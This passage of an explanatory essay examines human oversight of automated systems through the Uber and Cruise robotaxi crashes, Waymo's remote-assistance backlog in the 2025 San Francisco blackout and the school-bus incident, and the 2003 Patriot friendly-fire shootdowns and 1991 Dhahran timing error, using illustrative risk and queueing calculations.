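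The software was still at fault, because it failed to predict a collision with an object it had detected in good time and then delayed its response. The operator didn't cause either failure, though she could probably have prevented the collision. Uber was also responsible for how it used her. The NTSB criticised the company's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of protection against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

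The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while Arizona prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, according to The Truth About Cars' *Pedestrian Trapped Under Cruise Vehicle in San Francisco*.

Koopman thinks a safety driver in Cruise's car would probably have prevented the dragging. That is plausible, since even a distracted person would have felt the wheel go over something. But the crash in Tempe shows that designers can't count on a person in the driver's seat to react within a second or two. If that person isn't watching, the car is deciding without its operator, and the software must be able to make an emergency stop by itself.

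### Braking at once, moving later

Uber's software waited one second when it had 1.2 seconds left before impact. Cruise's car, after stopping, waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, although it had no urgent reason to move. In both cases, the designers set the delay without enough regard for the consequences of waiting.

Before the impact, the robotaxi was travelling at 18.4 mph, so every tenth of a second it waited to brake took away 0.8 metres of stopping distance. It was right to brake for an object it hadn't identified, and should have done so sooner. After the first stop, waiting another ten seconds on a city street with a 25 mph limit would have done very little harm, while moving could do irreversible harm.

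Designers can compare the two risks directly. Suppose *p* is the chance that somebody is under the car and *D* the harm from dragging them, while *q* is the chance that another vehicle hits the stationary car during the wait and *C* the harm from that crash. Moving at once makes sense only if

*q* × *C* > *p* × *D*

Suppose that after a collision with a presumed pedestrian, the chance that moving the car would drag the person (*p*) is 1 in 10, and the chance that staying put would lead to a second crash (*q*) is 1 in 1,000. Moving would then be justified only if the second crash were more than 100 times as harmful as the dragging. On a motorway or a level crossing, *q* is much higher, so a rule that a car must never move after a collision would be wrong there. The designers would have to write those exceptions in advance.

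A faster computer could have helped the robotaxi brake, but not decide whether to move again. That decision required more evidence, either from the car's cameras or from a person who could look at the images. Waiting for a person works only if someone answers, and a company with hundreds of cars may receive more requests at once than its remote staff can handle.

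## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout (2025)

Cruise's remote staff connected to their car within five seconds, but too late to keep it from moving. During the blackout in the same city on Saturday 20 December 2025, so many Waymo robotaxis sent requests for help at once that some waited minutes for a response, in traffic lanes and at junctions.

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then crosses in turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes the software also sent a person a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car stayed where it was until somebody answered.

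Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. Around 5 p.m., the cars sent far more requests than usual, and the answers slowed down. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots.

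### Counting the stops

The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the police, the fire department and the emergency managers.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Their stops of two minutes or more | Waymo |
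| 42 | Incidents with driverless cars reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight (6 on the Saturday before) | SFMTA |
| 7 | Incidents among those 42 in which a Waymo car blocked public transport | SFMTA |
| 31 | Calls by 911 dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in all | SFMTA |

Two later accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), says over 1,500 stalled. Waymo's filing allows for at most 829 cars, with an average of nearly two long stops each. The company adds that some of those stops were unrelated to dark signals, because the count includes cars held up in ordinary traffic.

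More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This figure doesn't account for how long the cars stood there, so a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop count the same. People had to move the rest. Waymo told KQED of 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders, which is consistent with the remaining 4 percent. The city's records, however, show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

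Fire department records identify three cases in which a Waymo car hindered an emergency crew. At 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found one blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units in. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:43 p.m., a dispatcher called the hotline about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue, and was still on hold ten minutes later. By then, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's chief executive about it, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

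The backlog of requests probably doesn't explain the case of the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two and a half hours before the backlog began. It could explain the other two cases.

### What the remote staff do

Like Cruise's staff, Waymo's remote assistants advise a car only when it sends a request, and they don't steer or brake. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the car's software can use or reject their advice. A separate Event Response Team in the United States deals with crashes and emergency services. Only that team can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

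In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Some work in Arizona and Michigan, others in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to the American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines, so transmission alone adds about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds to each question and answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-car companies, treats the longer delay as a safety risk and cites research in which 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. That is a serious concern when a person is steering a moving car, but an extra fifth of a second hardly matters for a car already stopped at a dark junction when the queue lasts minutes. At a hearing before San Francisco's supervisors on 2 March 2026, a Waymo manager said that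 the assistants' location had played no part in the trouble, and he was probably right about latency. Markey's office makes a stronger objection that the assistants abroad, about half of the total, need only a local driving licence and may know American road rules less well.

### How a queue forms

Apart from the 70 assistants, the numbers in this example are illustrative. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening, 800 cars that each send a request every half hour produce about 27 requests a minute, so most of the assistants are idle. If a blackout makes each car send a request every three minutes, the total rises to about 267 a minute, and the queue grows by about 127 requests a minute.

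It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. The queue settles when so many cars are standing still that the rest send only as many requests as the assistants can clear. If the assistants clear *μ* requests a minute and a car drives for *Z* minutes between requests, the number of cars on the move is at most

*μ* × *Z* = 140 × 3 = 420

The other 380 cars are stopped, 70 of them with an assistant and 310 in the queue. Each request stops a car for about 2.7 minutes (380/140), long enough to count as one of the regulator's two-minute stops.

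With the same staff, a fleet of up to 490 cars would have little or no queue, since 420 could drive while 70 got their answers. Each car beyond 490 would add one to the number standing still. So a procedure that has worked well for a fleet of 400 can fail badly with 800, even if the cars themselves are the same. Waymo similarly explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

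The real numbers must have been different, though. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to one request, all within a single hour, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per request could have handled the resulting 117 requests a minute. Either the answers took much longer, or fewer assistants were free, or the cars sent repeated requests and also needed help with other things, such as the traffic jams around them. Outsiders can't tell which. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to tell the supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help.

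The problem is hard to staff for because one event disrupted the whole fleet at once. Cars usually need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van on one street and a fire hose on another, so the total number of requests stays fairly steady. At 27 requests a minute, chance rarely adds more than ten or fifteen, so a capacity of 140 looks generous. A manager who plans from months of ordinary evenings will have far too few people during a blackout. Waymo told the supervisors that it analyses demand in detail and can add assistants accordingly, but calling people in takes time, and here requests exceeded what the staff could handle within an hour of starting to rise.

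Stanford CIS points out that some stationary robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could mean moving another first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. The surge also slowed the hotline that firefighters and dispatchers use to have a car moved. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on it, mostly on hold, on a day when San Francisco's 911 centre received 3,978 calls instead of its usual 2,785.

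Dispatchers had struggled with the hotline before. On 8 June 2025, they made five calls to it, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and that time too it took a text from the mayor to get one. This weakens Waymo's description of the blackout as a novel challenge, though dark signals on that scale may have been new to the company.

### A wrong answer from a person

An assistant who answers promptly can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in this situation, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

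The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo had already updated its software in November because some of its cars slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over the problem. In January, the car behaved correctly until it received the assistant's answer. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause and is investigating a further case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

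Markey's report raises the possibility that the assistant lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture. Both explanations are unlikely. The assistant was in Michigan, and the bus was standing still with its arms out, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same scene. It is harder to answer the report's other question, which is why the car followed dangerous advice when all the companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore it.

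Software can treat an assistant's answer as evidence and weigh it against what the sensors show. Suppose that the car puts the odds that the bus's signals are active at 9 to 1, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly one time in 50 (both figures are illustrative). After a "no", the odds become

9 × (0.02/0.98) ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of about 16 percent. That is far too high for driving past a bus while children are getting on. The car should stay put and ask a second person, or wait until the bus folds in its arms, which costs it perhaps a minute. If the car had instead put the odds at even, the same "no" would bring the probability down to 2 percent. How much an assistant's answer should count therefore depends on how sure the car was beforehand, and on how bad it would be to get it wrong.

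A remote human can also help a great deal. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a student at low speed and stopped in its lane almost immediately. NTSB investigators report that a remote assistant called 911 before directing the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

### Letting the cars decide more

After the blackout, Waymo changed the software so that its cars request help less often. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there to expect dark traffic signals, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about failed signals suddenly increase. Waymo says the cars will cross junctions with dark signals "more decisively".

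There is a good argument for this. When a car's cameras show a dark signal on a normal day, one possibility is that the signal is lit and the car has misread it, for instance because a truck hides the lamp. Suppose that one signal in 10,000 is really dark, and that the software wrongly classifies one lit signal in 10,000 as dark. Then about half of all its "dark" readings are false, and asking a person is well worth the delay. In a blackout where 90 percent of the signals are off, only about one "dark" reading in 90,000 is false, and asking the same question is nearly pointless. (These figures are again illustrative.)

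Besides recognising that the signal is dark, the car has to judge whether other drivers will take turns. On 20 December, police officers were also directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where the four-way-stop rule doesn't apply. The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence of how well the cars handle these situations than they seem, because Waymo hasn't separated the crossings that an assistant confirmed from those the cars made alone, and only the crossings made alone show how the cars will do with less help.

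The region mark also has to reach the cars. If an earthquake brought down the mobile network as well as the power, a car might receive neither the mark nor an answer from an assistant, and would have to rely on what its designers had put on board.

### Is a stopped car a safe car?

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking. The company said that its cars had recognised the dark signals in most cases, that it had already made improvements, and that it could not speculate about how first responders had experienced the evening. The city wants state regulators to require emergency plans that scale with the size of a fleet, joint exercises with public agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long.

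Waymo's position is reasonable for one car at one junction. A driver who isn't sure it is safe to cross should wait, because a collision is worse than a few minutes' delay for the traffic behind. But the harm from stopping grows with the number of cars that stop. Suppose an ambulance has to pass ten junctions, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blocked, independently of the others. The ambulance then has about a 1 percent chance of meeting a blockage. If more stopped cars raise the chance at each junction to 1 in 20, the ambulance's chance rises to about 40 percent. Tests of a single car can't measure this effect, and neither can Waymo's crash statistics, because they don't count patients whose care is delayed.

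The city concedes that its evidence is incomplete. Its staff were busy with the emergency and recorded few of the blocked buses and trams, and they often couldn't separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. Waymo has data that could fill many of these gaps. It first claimed that even the number of stops was confidential, then released the total three weeks later. At the hearing, it still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Until Waymo discloses this, the three fire department cases are the best evidence available, and they show that stopping wasn't harmless.

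It might have helped to limit how long a car waits for an answer, so that after, say, 30 seconds it looks for a place to pull over on its own. Pulling over was the wrong response for a car with a person underneath it, but a car stopped at a dark signal hasn't hit anyone. The car could also send its request before it reaches the junction, so that it blocks less traffic if it has to wait. Neither change would need more staff, but both would need free kerb space, which a jammed street may not have.

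Philip Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size (Roy, 2025, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). A California law has already set one such condition. From 1 July 2026, companies must run a phone line that connects first responders to a human within 30 seconds, KQED reports. The fire department and the emergency managers asked to send their "avoid the area" messages straight into Waymo's software, but the company's representative wouldn't commit to that at the hearing.

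Robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals could make the next blackout worse. Police and firefighters have often cleared stalled cars by getting in and driving them away. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that a vehicle with no human controls would need a tow truck instead.

### Floods and freeways in 2026

The stoppages continued. On 1 March, the day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. In May, some cars failed to stop and drove into flooded roads in Texas. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and tightened the weather limits on where they could go. On 18 November, during heavy rain in San Francisco, cars stopped in flooded streets and blocked junctions, and Waymo paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*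 (2026).

No investigation has established that the May correction caused the November stoppages. To reduce both missed alarms (driving into deep water) and false alarms (refusing to cross a shallow puddle), the software has to estimate how deep the water is, which is difficult from a camera image of its surface.

That same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and that a second incident the next day involved highway patrol vehicles. A video shows a Waymo car trying to get past patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. The cars should have held back here, so a general instruction to be either more decisive or more cautious would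 have been wrong in some situations.

With more storms forecast, Waymo took its Bay Area cars off the road at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, before the worst of the weather arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads", the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). City officials had discussed the forecast with Waymo for several days. The substation fire in December 2025 came without warning, and most of the reports about stalled cars reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m. that evening, after Waymo had suspended its rides.

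## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft (2003)

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptor missiles at them. Unlike Waymo's remote assistants, its operators sit at the controls throughout and can step in without being asked. In principle, they could have prevented both losses, but they had very little time, and most of their information came from the computer they were supposed to check.

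A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station where the crew works, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The computer combines successive radar detections of an object into a track, then classifies the track as an aircraft or some type of missile.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to confuse one kind of track with another.

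### A jet that matched a missile's profile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The aircraft was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

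The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at them. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

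The computer recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. Suppose, for example, that one type of missile approaches at 250 to 400 metres per second and another at 600 to 900. A rule that covers both may accept anything between 250 and 900, including a fast jet, even if the enemy has only the second type. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

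The Tornado's IFF (Identification Friend or Foe) equipment should have shown that it was friendly by replying automatically to a coded radio signal. The battery sent the encrypted signal, Mode 4, and got no reply. It couldn't use the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft had, because nobody had loaded the codes. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the equipment replied to any signal during the mission. The crew could follow the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF only if they knew it had failed.

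The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought this poor connection might have contributed to the missing codes. It also thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the air traffic.

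The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a figure of less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time the crew had and the time they took.

The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. As an illustration, suppose a real missile was 60 seconds away, approaching at 700 metres per second, and the interceptor averaged 1,000 metres per second. An interceptor fired at once would meet the missile about 25 kilometres from the battery, and one fired 30 seconds later would meet it about 12 kilometres away. Waiting would leave less time for a second shot, but the first would still be possible.

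US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The board's explanation is more useful to designers because IFF equipment will sometimes fail, and one fault shouldn't be enough to get a friendly aircraft shot down.

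### An order that fired a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, the computer showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under the director's command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a newer type, the PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find its target at the end of its flight. Because there was no missile, the seeker locked on to an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant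 Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home.

Central Command's investigators instead found that two batteries had misidentified the jet itself as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In both accounts, the computer reported a missile where there was none. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

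The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that Patriots had already fired at phantom targets in 1991, and that an Army official later admitted that electronic noise from other US systems had caused the false targets. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery in 2003, recalled that crews saw incoming missiles that didn't exist or were really friendly aircraft.

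Keeping the launchers on standby gave people an extra step before firing, but it also meant that the familiar order to ready a launcher could start an attack in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, that order only prepares the launcher. The designers could have required a separate command to fire after any launcher left standby. An Army board instead recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unfair, and Central Command took no disciplinary action, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

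In a third incident, on 24 March, a Patriot battery locked its radar on an F-16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The Defense Science Board reports that the US aircraft fired on the battery, believing it was an enemy one.

### Four false alarms for every missile

Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board calls this a ratio of 4,000 friendly to one enemy. Such a ratio makes even a rare classification error dangerous. If there are *N* friendly tracks for each hostile one, and the computer wrongly classifies a fraction *f* of the friendly ones as missiles, then each real missile comes with

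*N* × *f* = 4,000 × 0.001 = 4

false alarms, at an illustrative error rate of 0.1 percent. If the computer detects every real missile, the chance that a track it calls a missile really is one is

1/(1 + *N* × *f*) = 1/5

or 20 percent. The error rate and the ratio of friendly to hostile tracks both matter:

| Friendly tracks per hostile one | Error rate | False alarms per real missile | Chance that an alarm is real |
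|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 4,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The last row represents a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the sky. An operator who trusted every alarm would almost always be right in that attack, but would be wrong four times out of five in Iraq with the same software. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. In CERNA's terms, the program's assumptions were no longer relevant, even if its error rate hadn't changed.

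However, the board's ratio compares sorties with missile engagements and doesn't count tracks. Several of the roughly 60 batteries could observe the same aircraft, perhaps many times, so the board estimated that there could have been millions of observations. The error rate per observation is unknown, because a misclassification that didn't lead to a launch might never appear in the public record.

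The public figures still show a high error rate. US Patriot batteries made only 11 engagements in total, Hawley reports, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The rate looks much lower, about one in 20,000, when the two shootdowns are compared with all 41,000 sorties.

### Why a veto added so little

A second opinion can remove most false alarms if it is independent of the first. If an operator rejects nine out of ten of the computer's false alarms, the four false alarms per real missile fall to 0.4. But if the operator looks at the computer's symbol and agrees with it 99 times out of 100, the number falls only to 3.96. An operator who rejects alarms will also reject some real missiles, so the veto is worth having only if the operator has evidence that distinguishes them from false alarms.

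The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence independent of the computer's classification. The screen showed a missile, and there was no reply to the IFF signal, but the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the track, so the operators couldn't count it as separate confirmation. A missing reply was also weak evidence of an enemy, since the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises.

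A controller who knew the flight schedule could have supplied independent evidence of the Tornado's identity. The aircraft was one of a pair and was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base. A short radio message might have been enough to identify it, but the battery had no direct connection to anyone who could have sent one.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves, and at step six, it acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The difference between these human roles shrinks if the human almost always approves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, so the decision to fire wasn't formally delegated, but they based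 it almost entirely on the computer's assessment.

Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. US rules had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but he writes that nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials might consider the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Patriot shootdowns alongside three cases in which air defences shot down airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

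### Trusting the system without question

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. Operators become complacent, as the one in Uber's test car did, and they need time to understand the situation before they can usefully intervene.

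But Hawley traced the losses to decisions made well before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers didn't fully correct the problem in later software, and the crews' training and procedures didn't cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army then reduced the operators' training and experience. Crews practised fixed drills, and units measured readiness by how well crews performed them. The drills included too few ambiguous tracks or false alarms to teach operators when to doubt what the screen showed. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

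Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias. The operators' trust was a reasonable response to what the Army had taught them. An operator who has seen only correct classifications in training has had no chance to learn what a wrong one looks like. Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

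Teaching operators to distrust every alarm would have been no better, since they would then hold fire against real missiles. Hawley wants crews to learn from difficult cases when the system is reliable and when it needs a closer look. Such training might have taught the crew to take a few more seconds to check the Tornado, which appeared as a lone missile on a known return route and gave no reply in an IFF mode that was unreliable.

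### A third of a second at Dhahran

Patriot had also failed to stop an enemy missile. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to defend the nearby air base didn't fire, which GAO traced to a small error in how the battery's computer calculated time.

The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer cut off the extra digits to fit a 24-bit register. The stored number was about 0.0000000954 too small.

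That error was harmless at first, but it grew with every tick of the clock. After 100 hours, the count had reached 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The software used the time and the missile's speed to calculate a range gate, the region of the sky where the radar should look next. In GAO's table, an error of 0.3433 seconds shifts the gate by 687 metres, which implies a speed of 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres. GAO equates a shift of 55 metres with 20 percent, so the gate was about 275 metres wide. The missile was outside the gate once the shift exceeded half that width, which happened after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

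The designers expected Patriot to defend against Soviet aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed at fixed sites and ran for days. The software was adequate for the running time the designers expected, but nobody had told the crews what that time was.

The Army had a warning. On 11 February, Israeli data showed the 20 percent shift after eight hours of running. Officials had the software corrected by 16 February, but they assumed that other users weren't running their batteries that long. They didn't use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking missiles, although a simple proportion gives the answer:

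8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours

On 21 February 1991, Army officials warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, the area where the radar looks for its target, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset its clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reports that the corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. It did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there.

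The Israelis found the shift because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down.

### The case for automatic defence

A human veto couldn't have saved the soldiers at Dhahran, because the computer never showed the crew a target. Requiring human approval for every launch can also cause missed alarms, because approval takes time and a Scud travelling at 3,750 miles per hour covers nearly 17 kilometres in ten seconds. If several Scuds arrive together, the decisions pile up, as the requests from Waymo's cars did, and the last approval may come too late.

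Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that defending against many ballistic missiles at once requires a high degree of automation. Operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed or hold it back. The Defense Science Board judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements against actual missiles in 2003 successful and the ninth probably successful. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

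Even a high rate of false alarms doesn't always make it wrong to fire. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *M* the number of people a real missile would kill if the crew held fire, and *F* the number who would die if the crew shot down a friendly aircraft. If there is no time to learn more, firing costs fewer lives on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If the missile is heading for a barracks and would kill 28 people, and the alternative is a jet with two on board, firing is better whenever *p* is above about 7 percent. The illustrative 20 percent from the base-rate calculation is more than enough. If it is an anti-radiation missile that would kill three people at the radar, *p* must exceed 40 percent, so 20 percent is too low. (The calculation assumes that every missile hits. It also ignores the people whom the battery could no longer protect if it lost its radar.)

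A single setting for all threats is therefore too crude. When there is time, waiting for more evidence may be better than either firing or ruling out the threat. Designers could let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles heading for people, but require evidence beyond the display before it fires at slower or more ambiguous tracks. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode as largely all-or-none, with few points where an operator can influence an engagement. The system already had some basis for distinguishing among ballistic missiles, since crews in 2003 didn't fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

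### What changed after 2003

The quickest change was a tighter limit on the Patriot units' authority to fire. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the units, required them to get specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Had this rule been in place earlier, it would probably have saved the Tornado, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so nobody found out whether the rule would have let one through. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

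The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, sharing information better between air defence systems, repairing Mode 4 and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after takeoff. He also recommended that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the equipment could fail, so that crews would know when to use the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

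The Army revised Patriot's software and tested a new battalion-level coordination centre, which would make firing decisions with a wider view of the airspace than a two-person crew in a van has. It also changed its training, so crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks that perhaps the most important change is accepting that the system can be wrong, but he found that training hadn't become much longer and that operators still left their posts before mastering them.

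The new software and coordination centre were meant to prevent another such loss, but in their 2006 test, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. In 2017, Hawley reported that such errors continued in later tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. The armed services also still struggle to make their air and missile defences work together, according to Behrens, an Army colonel who has commanded Patriot units.

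Other air defence crews have made similar mistakes. In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several contributing problems, some of them systemic. The shootdown came hours after the group's first strike on Houthi targets in Yemen, and drones and anti-ship missiles had arrived earlier than the crew expected.

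## Attack drones that continue after their signal is jammed

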